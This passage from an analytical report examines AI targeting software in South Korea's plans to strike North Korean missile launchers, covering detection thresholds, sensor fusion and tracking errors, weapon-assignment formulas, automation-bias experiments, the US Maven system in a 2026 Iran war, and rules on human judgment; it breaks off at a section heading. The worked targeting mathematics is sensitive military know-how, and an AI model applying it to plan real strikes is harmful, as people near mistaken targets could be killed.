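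The simple calculation requires the signs to be independent within the harmless cases too, but a large drill produces many of them together. Launchers, support trucks and radio traffic all appear because one headquarters ordered the exercise. Suppose 1 percent of the harmless cases are drills in which each sign is as likely as in a real preparation. All four signs then appear together in harmless cases about 100 times as often as the simple calculation implies, nearly always during drills. When all four appear, the chance of a real preparation is about 9 percent instead of 91. Using four different sensors would not correct this error, because all four would accurately detect the same drill.

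Analysts learn more from signs that drills do not produce, such as a call-up of reserves or officials leaving the capital. These signs may take days to develop, so analysts can often weigh them before any launcher appears and give the commander a better initial estimate of how likely an attack is. But North Korea might not need to call up reserves or move officials before a surprise attack by a dozen launchers whose crews already train together.

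## Software that identifies targets and recommends strikes

If a dozen launchers came out of hiding with no early sign, such as a call-up of reserves, analysts would have minutes to distinguish them from other traffic on North Korean roads. South Korea and the United States are buying decision-support systems to help them. These systems sort sensor data, propose targets or recommend weapons, but a person gives the order to strike. A target nomination is a proposal, by an analyst or a program, to attack a specific object.

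South Korea plans to use AI in the Kill Chain to identify and track targets and to respond to several at once. According to Suon Choi's *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (2026), the aims are to shorten strike decisions and minimize errors. These aims can conflict because catching errors usually means spending longer on checks.

### From an image to a recommended weapon

A nomination depends on a chain of functions, and a mistake early in the chain carries through to the end.

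| Function | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellite, aircraft or drone images | Possible launchers, each with a score | Misses a launcher under netting or flags a fuel truck |
| Fusion | Reports from several sensors | One object with a combined position and identity | Merges two vehicles or counts one twice |
| Tracking | A series of positions | A path and a predicted next position | Jumps to another vehicle at a junction |
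| Ranking | Identified objects and the commander's priorities | An ordered list of targets | Puts a decoy at the top |
| Weapon assignment | Targets, weapons and chances of a kill | A weapon for each target | Uses an outdated position or kill chance |
| Damage assessment | Images taken after the strike | Destroyed, damaged or missed | Reports a burned decoy as a dead launcher |

A detection program learns from images in which people have marked the launchers, then scores new images by how closely they resemble those examples. Image resolution limits what it can learn. A ten-meter vehicle is 20 pixels long when each pixel spans half a meter, but only about three pixels long when each spans three meters, which is too few to tell a launcher from a timber truck.

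Another approach is to compare two images of the same place and flag whatever has changed. This can reveal a vehicle on a road that was empty an hour ago, even if the program was never trained on that type of vehicle. It can also flag snow, shadows and ordinary traffic.

The software can run at a field command post or aboard the drone itself. Kim Mu-seong's master's thesis on South Korean artillery, *AI 기반 화력운용통제체계 발전방안 연구* ("A Study on Developing an AI-Based Fire Control System") (김, 2026), compares the two. A drone that analyzes its own images can keep working if jamming cuts its link, but it has room only for a smaller model. The command post can run a larger model and combine data from many sensors, as long as the data reach it.

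### Missed launchers and false ones

Someone has to choose the score at which the software flags a vehicle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one set of images covers 50 launchers and 10,000 other large vehicles. The other vehicles' scores follow a bell curve centered on 0, and the launchers' scores follow one centered on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, a threshold t gives

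share of launchers missed = Φ(t − 3)

share of other vehicles flagged = 1 − Φ(t)

The last column below shows how long one analyst would need to check every flag at 30 seconds each.

| Threshold | Launchers missed, of 50 | Other vehicles flagged, of 10,000 | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,587 | Nearly 14 hours |
| 2 | 8 | 228 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 3 | 25 | 13 | 19 minutes |

The software may score all 10,050 vehicles in seconds, but at the middle threshold ten analysts would still need more than 13 minutes to check the vehicles it flags. That is most of the 16 minutes that a solid-fuel launcher might be exposed. With a higher threshold, the software would flag fewer vehicles and the check would be shorter, but more launchers would go undetected.

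Only a better detector or better images can reduce missed launchers and false alarms at the same time. If the launchers' scores centered on 4 instead of 3, a threshold of 3 would miss eight launchers, the same number as in the middle row, but would flag 13 other vehicles instead of 228.

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a launcher than to flag a harmless vehicle. If a miss is k times as bad, the threshold that minimizes the total harm in this example is

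t = 1.5 + ⅓ ln(200/k)

where 200 is the number of other vehicles per launcher. If the two errors are equally bad, t is about 3.3, and the software misses 30 of the 50 launchers while flagging about five other vehicles. If a miss is 100 times as bad, t falls to about 1.7, and the software misses five launchers and flags roughly 420 other vehicles.

Engineers can measure the two bell curves but not k, which depends on what happens after a flag. If an analyst checks each flag, a false one wastes half a minute of the analyst's time, and a low threshold makes sense. If an officer with four minutes to decide is likely to strike whatever the software has flagged, a false flag could start a war, so the same threshold would be dangerous even though the software is identical.

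### Combining reports and following a vehicle

Fusion software has to judge whether two reports describe the same vehicle before it can combine them. If they do, and their errors are independent, the combined position has an error of

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the errors of the two sensors. Two sensors with errors of 50 meters each give a combined error of about 35 meters.

But suppose the reports came from two trucks 400 meters apart. The software would place a single vehicle halfway between them, 200 meters from either truck, and still report an error of only 35 meters. A ballistic missile aimed at that point would miss both trucks, because Jung's figures imply that it destroys a launcher only within about 64 meters. The mistake is hard to notice because agreement between two sensors normally makes a report more trustworthy.

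Tracking software predicts where the vehicle should be next and then corrects the prediction with each new sighting. A common method, the Kalman filter, weighs the two by their errors:

new estimate = prediction + K × (sighting − prediction)

K = σp²/(σp² + σs²)

Here σp is the error of the prediction and σs is the error of the sighting. If the prediction has an error of 90 meters and the sighting has an error of 30 meters, K is 0.9. If the sighting is then 200 meters beyond the predicted point, the software moves its estimate 180 meters toward the sighting.

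If no sensor detects the vehicle for several minutes, the prediction error grows, K approaches 1, and the software relies almost entirely on the next sighting. That is sensible if the sighting is of the same vehicle. But if a launcher enters a tunnel and a similar truck drives out, the software can continue the track smoothly with the truck and still label it as the launcher that analysts identified earlier.

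### Ranking targets and assigning weapons

Ranking software turns a commander's priorities into numbers. The inputs Kim Mu-seong lists are the target's position and range, the threat it poses, its distance from friendly troops and possible harm to civilians. A small change in the software's confidence in an identification can change the ranking. Suppose a missile launcher is worth 10 points and a rocket battery 3. If the software assigns a 30 percent probability that one target is a launcher and a 90 percent probability that another is a battery, their expected values are 3 and 2.7, and the possible launcher ranks first. If the launcher's probability falls to 25 percent, its expected value drops to 2.5 and the battery ranks first.

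The next task is to match weapons to targets. Let Vⱼ be the value of target j and pᵢⱼ the chance that weapon i destroys it. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it doesn't. The standard weapon-assignment problem is to minimize

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

with each weapon going to at most one target. The product is the chance that a target survives every weapon fired at it, assuming that the weapons succeed or fail independently. The sum is therefore the value that the attacker expects to leave standing.

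Suppose two launchers are worth 10 and 6, and two missiles are available. Missile A has an 80 percent chance of destroying the first launcher and a 70 percent chance of destroying the second. Missile B's chances are 60 and 30 percent.

| Assignment | Calculation | Expected value left |
|---|---|---|
| A to the first, B to the second | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.7 | 6.2 |
| B to the first, A to the second | 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 | 5.8 |
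| Both to the first | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 6 | 6.8 |
| Both to the second | 10 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 11.26 |

The best solution is to send missile A, the better of the two, to the less valuable launcher, because missile B is much worse than A against that launcher but only somewhat worse against the more valuable one. An officer might well choose the opposite assignment.

There are about 10³⁴ ways to assign all 20 weapons in an arsenal to 50 targets, so practical software uses shortcuts that quickly find a good assignment but don't guarantee the best one. The quality of the answer also depends on the accuracy of the inputs. If the second launcher has an even chance of being a decoy, its expected value falls from 6 to 3, and the best choice is to fire both missiles at the first. If missile B would arrive after the launchers had fired, its chance of success falls to zero, and missile A should go to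 the first launcher.

The assumption that each missile hits or misses independently can also fail. Under that assumption, two missiles aimed at the first launcher leave it an 8 percent chance of survival. But if both use the same coordinates, and those are wrong 20 percent of the time, the launcher will survive at least that often, however many missiles are fired at those coordinates.

The standard formula has a more serious limitation for a strike before launch. Firing another weapon can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged, so the formula never favors holding fire. It has no term for killing civilians or for starting a war by mistake. In the example, the best assignment saves 10.2 points of the original 16. Suppose a strike on launchers that were not about to attack would cost 50 points, and let q be the chance that the attack is real. Striking is then worthwhile only if

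10.2q > 50(1 − q)

which requires q to be above 83 percent. The software can solve the assignment in a moment, but a person has to supply both the 50 and the q, and those are the hardest numbers in the problem.

Damage assessment can save missiles when there is time for it. If each missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying a launcher, firing two together succeeds 96 percent of the time. Firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss achieves the same 96 percent with an average of 1.2 missiles. This works only if the assessment is correct and the launcher is still there. Against a launcher a few minutes from firing, there would rarely be time for a second shot, so striking quickly means using more missiles and accepting less certainty.

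### What South Korea has, is building and plans

Most of South Korea's software for these functions is still in development. The table gives its status in early December 2026.

| System | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI border surveillance | Analyze camera footage along the front line | In use |
| Army Tactical Command Information System (ATCIS) | Connect army command posts | Upgraded version in use; described as groundwork for AI |
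| Allied Korea Joint Command and Control System (AKJCCS) | Direct combined South Korean and US operations | In use since 2015; AI upgrade due in 2029 |
| AI for the Korean Command and Control System (KCCS) | Assess threats and recommend weapons | In development until May 2030 |
| "AI Staff Officer" | Assist military staff | Model planned by 2028 |
| Geospatial platform | Combine satellite and map data to find targets | Research study and prototype |
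| Defense AI centers | Develop military AI | One of five open |

The border system is the clearest case of AI in daily use. Front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division use it to analyze surveillance footage, which lets them replace or assist human sentries. Analyzing footage of a fence is much easier than searching satellite images of mountains, because the background at the fence rarely changes and almost anyone who appears there is worth checking.

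It is less clear whether ATCIS already uses AI. Suon Choi lists it among systems that do, but later describes the completed upgrade as groundwork for teams of soldiers and unmanned vehicles. The second description seems more accurate. Kim Mu-seong writes that South Korean artillery still passes targets and fire requests up and down the chain of command largely by hand, and that the country's forces have not yet used an AI-based fire command system in operations.

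The allied system matters more for a joint strike because South Korean and American commanders would both use it. In December 2025, Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defense company, won a contract worth 93.7 billion won to upgrade the system. The upgrade is supposed to add AI analysis of the situation and automated decision support. South Korea hopes to take over wartime command of the allied forces in 2028. If the transfer and the upgrade both stay on schedule, its commanders would begin with the older system.

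On December 1, 2026, the same company announced that it had signed a contract for the next generation of South Korea's own command system. In *한화시스템, 전장 판단 돕는 국방 특화 AI 개발…2030년까지 구축* ("Hanwha Systems to Develop Defense AI for Battlefield Judgment by 2030"), Ryu Eun-ju (류, 2026) describes software that would combine satellite and drone images, radio conversations and radar signals in real time, then assess threats, recommend weapons and generate plans using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such a model could summarize hundreds of reports faster than a staff officer. But it can also produce a fluent account of weak evidence, which a hurried commander might find more convincing than a list of uncertain sightings.

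Much of the Hanwha project involves standardizing data and connecting databases, and the system has to run on a closed military network. Similarly, the army has maps, satellite images and other spatial data but can't readily use them together, according to Dawn's *South Korean military to integrate satellite, geospatial data* (2026). A new army study will design a platform, train models to detect changes in an area and build a web-based prototype. An unnamed military official told the newspaper that validation, security and integration with existing systems remain significant obstacles.

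The "AI Staff Officer" is a defense ministry goal, but Suon Choi gives little detail about it beyond its 2028 date. Kim Mu-seong uses a similar name for a proposed program that would recommend weapons and courses of action, though the ministry may mean something broader.

South Korea's first defense AI center opened on October 12, 2026, in Pangyo, south of Seoul, but it works on robots for jobs such as clearing mines. Two of the other four centers would contribute more to launcher strikes. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that a center in Yongsan will use classified data for command and control, and one in Yangjae will develop automated target recognition for the air force.

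The 2026 budget for a group of AI projects that includes command and control, intelligence analysis and target identification is 142.7 billion won, four times the previous year's. South Korea does not yet have a single system running from detection to strike. In September 2026, Han Jeong-ho (한, 2026) reported calls to build one in *AI가 바꾸는 미래 전장…탐지부터 타격까지 하나로 잇는다* ("AI Changes the Future Battlefield, Linking Detection to Strike").

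### The TIGER+ exercise

The army demonstrated part of this chain in Army TIGER+, the exercise mentioned earlier in which software recommended weapons and a battalion commander ordered the strikes. It was held on October 14, 2026, in Yangpyeong, east of Seoul. The army flew 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types, which sent live video to a command post. Some could also detect radio signals or take images at several wavelengths.

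Officers reviewed the software's recommendation, the commander made a decision, and a 120-millimeter self-propelled mortar fired. The army then sent three drones carrying grenades against a simulated troop concentration.

The exercise shows that South Korean units can connect drones, recommendation software and weapons, and that a battalion can use them with a commander giving the order. Bahk does not report how long each step took or how many recommendations were wrong, and describes no case in which the commander rejected one. Mistakes also mattered less than in a Kill Chain strike, because a poor recommendation would have wasted only a few mortar rounds.

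Army leaders acknowledged a shortage of operators and problems integrating the systems. They want one person to supervise several machines instead of controlling a single drone. That would put more sensors over the battlefield without adding people, but each operator would have less time to examine each picture.

### Maven and the US forces in Korea

The American Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, covers most of the same chain. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says the system combines data on one map, nominates targets, finds nearby weapons that could strike them, sends out the orders and assesses the results. The article also says that the US military has used it against Iran, and that it does in minutes work that took hundreds of people hours or days.

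Maven grew out of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began in late 2020. The headline of Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gives a possible rate of 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how many targets a team would identify correctly.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command used Maven and that the Pentagon planned to fund it permanently. Those commands include Indo-Pacific Command, to which US Forces Korea belongs. An official Army article, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026), describes the system's introduction into Army education. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026)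 reported that the Marine Corps had opened it to all its commands under a license that took effect on October 1.

American headquarters in Korea can therefore probably use Maven, but the official evidence is indirect. An Army announcement about the main spring exercise with South Korea, *Eighth Army enhances readiness, modernizes alliance during Freedom Shield 2026* (Choi, 2026), describes a parachute landing, a river crossing and a live-fire air assault, but doesn't mention targeting software. Even if the headquarters have access through a higher command, their staff may not use Maven to nominate North Korean launchers, and South Korean officers may not see the results.

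DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported in November 2026 that a Patriot battery in South Korea had become the Army's first operational one to complete certification on another system, the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS). IBCS is a missile defense system that connects radars and interceptors so that crews can shoot down incoming missiles. Its arrival in Korea therefore provides little evidence of how American forces would find a launcher before it fires.

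### Little evidence on hidden launchers

Public demonstrations have mostly used targets that were easier to find or track than a North Korean launcher. In May 2026 the South Korean company LIG D&A connected four unmanned boats to a simulator and ran practice battles against ships and submarines. The company said its software cut the time from detection to engagement to a tenth of what it had been, according to Choi Ran (최, 2026) in *무인기 수백 대, 누가 지휘하나* ("Hundreds of Drones: Who Commands Them?").

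In the earlier 16-minute example, if detection, identification and weapon preparation took a tenth as long, the commander would have about ten minutes to decide on a ballistic missile strike, but the cruise missile would still arrive nearly three minutes late.

A Hanwha demonstration in August came closer to the problem of finding hidden targets. A language model planned a search for naval mines, unmanned vessels carried it out, and image-analysis software identified where to clear them. Mines are hard to see, but missile launchers can also move into tunnels once a search begins.

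The war in Ukraine provides more realistic evidence, though not about North Korean launchers. Ukraine's GIS Arta software combines reports from drones and other sensors and assigns artillery to targets. Kim Mu-seong cites a RUSI estimate that Ukrainian forces identify about 1,500 targets a day with AI and can fire on some within two or three minutes of detection. Elsewhere in the thesis, Kim gives the time from identification to a fire order as seconds, so the figures may cover different parts of the process. The best-known example is the destruction of Russian forces crossing the Siverskyi Donets river, where tanks and bridges were in the open and Ukraine was already at war with Russia.

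The thesis concludes that AI can greatly improve speed and accuracy, but it bases this on published descriptions of foreign systems and calls for future performance tests. There appear to be no public figures for how often South Korean or American software finds real North Korean launchers, how often it mistakes something else for a launcher, or how much worse it performs against decoys and camouflage. Jung assumed South Korea would find 10 percent of launchers before launch, and without such figures outsiders can't tell whether software would raise that share.

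Even the military would find it difficult to measure how many launchers such software misses. Satellite images of North Korea show the launchers it found, but nobody outside the North knows how many others were there. In an exercise with South Korean vehicles, the organizers know where each one is, but the vehicles, roads and hiding places differ from the North's.

A program that finds all 20 launchers in an exercise could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one harmless vehicle in 10,000, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 harmless vehicles without a single false flag. They would also need to repeat the tests in snow, under cloud and against good decoys, because a result from a clear day on an open road would be weak evidence of how well the program finds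 a launcher leaving a tunnel at night.

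## How much human deliberation remains

Suppose software flags a vehicle on a road near Wonsan, identifies it as a launcher and recommends striking it with a ballistic missile. In the earlier example of a 16-minute exposure, the commander would have about four minutes to approve or refuse the strike, and faster software might add a few more. The commander would have to answer five questions in that time, only some of which could be answered with sensor data.

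### Five questions in four minutes

| Question | What software can add | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a launcher? | A comparison with known launchers | Whether it could be a good decoy |
| Is it about to fire? | Signs such as a raised missile, and an estimate of the time left | Whether the crew is only practicing the steps |
| Would the firing be an attack? | A comparison with past tests and a summary of other signs | What Kim Jong Un intends |
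| Who else would be hit? | An estimate of the people nearby and the likely damage | How many deaths the strike could justify |
| What would follow? | Simulations of North Korea's response | How much risk of war to accept |

Software helps most with the first two questions, though it can also suggest an answer to the third. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a former technology chief of the American Maven program as saying that large language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. It would be hard to measure how well they do this in Korea, because engineers have no real attacks to test them on. The last two questions depend partly on values, so even with a better estimate of the deaths, a commander must still decide how many to accept.

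The first three answers combine into one probability:

chance of an attack = chance it is a launcher × chance it is about to fire, if it is a launcher × chance the firing is an attack, if it is about to fire

Multiplying invented probabilities of 95, 80 and 50 percent gives 38 percent. Raising the first, for recognizing the launcher, to 100 percent would increase the result only to 40 percent. An officer who sees "95 percent" beside a picture of the vehicle may feel much surer of an attack than the evidence allows.

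### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead an officer to strike a fuel truck because software labeled it a launcher, or analysts to overlook a real launcher because the software didn't flag it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting, a survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including South Korea and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's and practiced five times. They then classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst,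 and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing.

People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. In the harder rounds, they switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. People with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time after its advice, those with a moderate amount 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Some knowledge of AI may therefore make people more likely to trust it than no knowledge would.

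Switching isn't always a mistake, because much of the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The curve is therefore better evidence about automation bias than the overall 23 percent.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to people closer to the job, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. The estimates for wrong advice alone,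 adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young public sample. This is encouraging because officers should trust a tested system more than an untested one. Training may explain the difference between the groups, but the cadets were also volunteers, knew more about AI and were already better at recognizing the aircraft.

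Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they treat as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust reliable algorithms. That figure is doubtful because many of the rounds counted as rejections may be ones in which the cadet had already given the answer that the AI recommended. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. Because the analysis covers 516, it seems not to have excluded the rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed.

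Both experiments set a task similar to the first question a commander would face, whether the object is a launcher, and their time limits were realistically short. Otherwise the task was much easier than deciding on a Korean strike, because nobody would die if a participant was wrong and the advice never concerned an enemy's intentions. Participants also had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer in the Kill Chain would usually see the software's nomination first, which could make it harder to form an independent view.

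Better software will reduce errors, but it may also make the remaining ones harder to catch, because an analyst who has watched it succeed 500 times has little reason to expect a mistake on the next vehicle. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven has improved greatly since. However, a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

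### Lists, standing rules and delegated authority

A commander can also give up judgment by approving targets in bulk, even without trusting the software too much. Suppose the software lists 50 launchers, each with a 95 percent chance of being real. The commander should expect two or three mistakes, and the chance that the whole list is correct is only about 8 percent. Four minutes divided among 50 targets is less than five seconds each. A commander who signs the list as a whole approves every strike, though nobody has considered most of them individually.

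When rules for a strike are agreed in advance, the people who write them effectively make the decision, without knowing the circumstances in which it will apply. A government might authorize a strike if two sensors confirm three launchers with raised missiles within range of Seoul. The officer on duty would then only have to check whether these conditions were met. North Korea's salvo of March 2026, a drill involving a dozen launchers, could have met them.

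Israel's use of Lavender, software that identified suspected fighters in Gaza, shows why the rules matter as much as the final check. Early reports said operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If commanders accept a lower confidence level, more wrong targets pass the check even when every operator follows the rules.

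Delegating authority to a junior officer saves the time needed to reach a senior one. The junior officer may also understand the sensor data better, but is less likely to know about a diplomatic message that arrived an hour ago. Delegation increases the number of people who can order a mistaken strike. If ten officers each have an independent 1 percent chance of doing so during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent.

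### How preparation can protect judgment

Settling the right questions in advance can give a commander more time to think. Staff can estimate in peacetime how many people live near a likely firing position and which weapon would endanger the fewest. The commander can then spend the four minutes judging whether an attack is coming. Political leaders can also discuss beforehand what risk of a mistaken war they would accept, which they could hardly do well for the first time after a launcher has been detected.

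Standing rules can also restrict a strike as well as authorize it. For example, a government could require evidence that a drill would not normally produce, such as a call-up of reserves, before anyone strikes first. It could also let a delegated authority expire after 12 hours unless a senior leader renews it, or make refusal the default if time runs out. Each of these rules would make a mistaken strike less likely, but would also make a North Korean surprise attack more likely to succeed. That added risk may be worth accepting, and leaders can weigh it more carefully before a crisis.

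Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best protection against automation bias is to make people check a program's output independently. An analyst could record a judgment of each image before seeing the software's label, as the participants did. At 30 seconds per vehicle, there would be time to do this for one launcher but not for 50. US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan argues in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They can hardly learn this from exercises in which every recommendation is correct, so exercises could include false nominations and give officers credit for refusing them.

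### Machine-made plans in the Air Force's 2025 trials

In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials, called DASH, that compared military planners with AI tools. The Air Force said that in the first trial AI made planning about seven times as fast without more mistakes. The second trial dealt with matching weapons to targets, and the third with wider plans that also covered routes, fuel and risk.

| Trial | Planners without AI | AI tools | Quality of the plans |
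|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially, about as accurate as the planners' |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48 percent valid for planners, 97 percent for the best tool |

The speed figures for the second trial come from a general quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The general also said that some of the machine's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A hurried officer is likely to miss errors like these. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the machine was about as accurate as humans, which is consistent with the general's account if the humans also made mistakes.

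Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports impressive results from the third trial, but they compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. Air Force training also doesn't usually cover the scenario used, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), so planners with more relevant practice might have done better than 48 percent.

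Officers may not deliberate more when software gives them more options. In the second trial, two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for one problem. In practice, the officer would read only the first few, so the software's ranking would largely determine the choice.

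A planning staff that needs 19 minutes would be too late to strike a launcher exposed for 16 minutes, and AI could provide a plan when there would otherwise be none. South Korea can avoid some of this delay by preparing plans for likely firing positions. The larger difference from the second trial is that a commander in Korea would first have to decide whether to strike at all. The trial didn't examine that decision, since its planners were given a set of targets and had to work out how to strike them.

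### The pace of the 2026 war with Iran

The largest wartime example of AI-assisted targeting is the Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign, published running totals of the targets it struck.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 48 hours | More than 1,250 | About 625 |
| First 13 days | About 6,000 | About 460 |
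| First 29 days | More than 11,000 | About 380 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* gives the first figure, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) give the others. Other accounts report more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. If those accounts are right, the second day's total was probably much lower.

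One thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time officers could spend reviewing each target depends on how they divided the work. Twenty people working around the clock on separate targets could give each one 29 minutes, while a single senior officer who had to approve every target would have at most 86 seconds for each, on average. CENTCOM hasn't published review times, so it isn't possible to tell from the strike counts which case is closer to what happened.

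Available accounts differ on how much people still deliberate. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said humans would always make the final decisions (DefenseScoop). In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, called the time for review "exceedingly small". Defense One (2026) argued that the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war showed targeting moving faster than people could validate it. More time alone might not have helped, though. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. They would have needed a newer image or a colleague who knew about the school.

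The closest parallel to hunting launchers is striking targets that emerged during the fighting. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there were more than 4,000 of these among the 13,000, according to LatestLY. That is about 105 a day. US forces can therefore approve strikes on newly found targets in large numbers. But the war had already begun, so officers didn't have to judge whether each target was about to be used to start one.

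### Time to think, or time for more strikes

Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 3 percent of their time analyzing data and 97 percent collecting it. That is less than two minutes of analysis per hour. If software did all the collecting, analysts could finish in two minutes with as much thought as before, or they could think for the whole hour. CSIS can therefore reasonably say that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing judgment, but whether it does depends on how commanders use the time saved.

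Participants in the Air Force trials saw different benefits in AI. A Canadian captain hoped that it would free time for "the human aspects of warfare". The American colonel who directed the trials was pleased that AI would let commanders carry out several strikes at once.

The record from Iran suggests that commanders mostly chose more strikes. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Feldstein argued that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with success. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the Pentagon had cut the CENTCOM team that checks for harm to civilians from ten people to one. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm, though the software's effect is difficult to separate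 from the effects of changes in policy and fighting.

Militaries can also use AI to check whether a strike should go ahead. After the Minab strike, CENTCOM tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. A program that searches for reasons not to strike, such as a new wall around a building, could add more to a commander's judgment than one that finds more targets. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features.

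Korea differs from Iran because the launcher's crew, rather than the commander, sets the deadline. If one launcher is out, the commander can use any minute that software saves to think, and a faster strike allows a longer wait for more evidence. In the earlier example, faster software gave the commander seven and a half minutes instead of four. But if four launchers come out together, the commander has less than two minutes for each. Both arguments can therefore be correct, depending on how many launchers appear.

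A commander may also feel pressure to act as soon as a strike is possible. Suon Choi warns that faster decisions could start hostilities sooner and leave less time to communicate with the North. South Korea is still likely to keep seeking faster decisions. Yoo (2026) reported in *AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul* that the war in Iran had made Seoul feel compelled to accelerate its military AI program.

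### What the rules require

The main American rule, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgment and doesn't cover software that only proposes targets. The directive allows some weapons to select their own targets after senior officials have reviewed the design, although Defense One describes Pentagon policy as requiring humans to select all targets.

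Contracts with AI companies have been another limit. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic, whose language model Maven used, to accept "any lawful use" of the model. Anthropic refused to drop terms restricting the model's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute mattered for weapons that fire without a human order, but it would not have changed how carefully an officer had to examine a target that Maven proposed.

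The United States also promoted an international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It says states should train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration addresses the problem more directly than the directive does, but it isn't binding.

South Korea has fewer specific rules. In September 2024 it hosted a summit in Seoul where about 60 governments endorsed another non-binding document, which calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI. The country's general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts systems used only for defense. A government committee therefore proposed a chief AI officer for defense and a separate Defense AI Framework Act, which it hoped the National Assembly would pass by mid-2026. The proposals were mainly meant to organize budgets, data and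 responsibility so that the military could adopt AI faster, according to Suon Choi's account from March 2026.

A rule that a person must give the order is easy to write and to check, but it would still permit a commander to approve strikes on 50 launchers from a list in four minutes. A stricter rule could require the commander to record, for each strike, what evidence besides the software's score pointed to an attack. The commander might not have time to comply during a salvo, so the government would have to decide beforehand whether the commander should hold fire in that case.

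## Who can order a strike in the alliance

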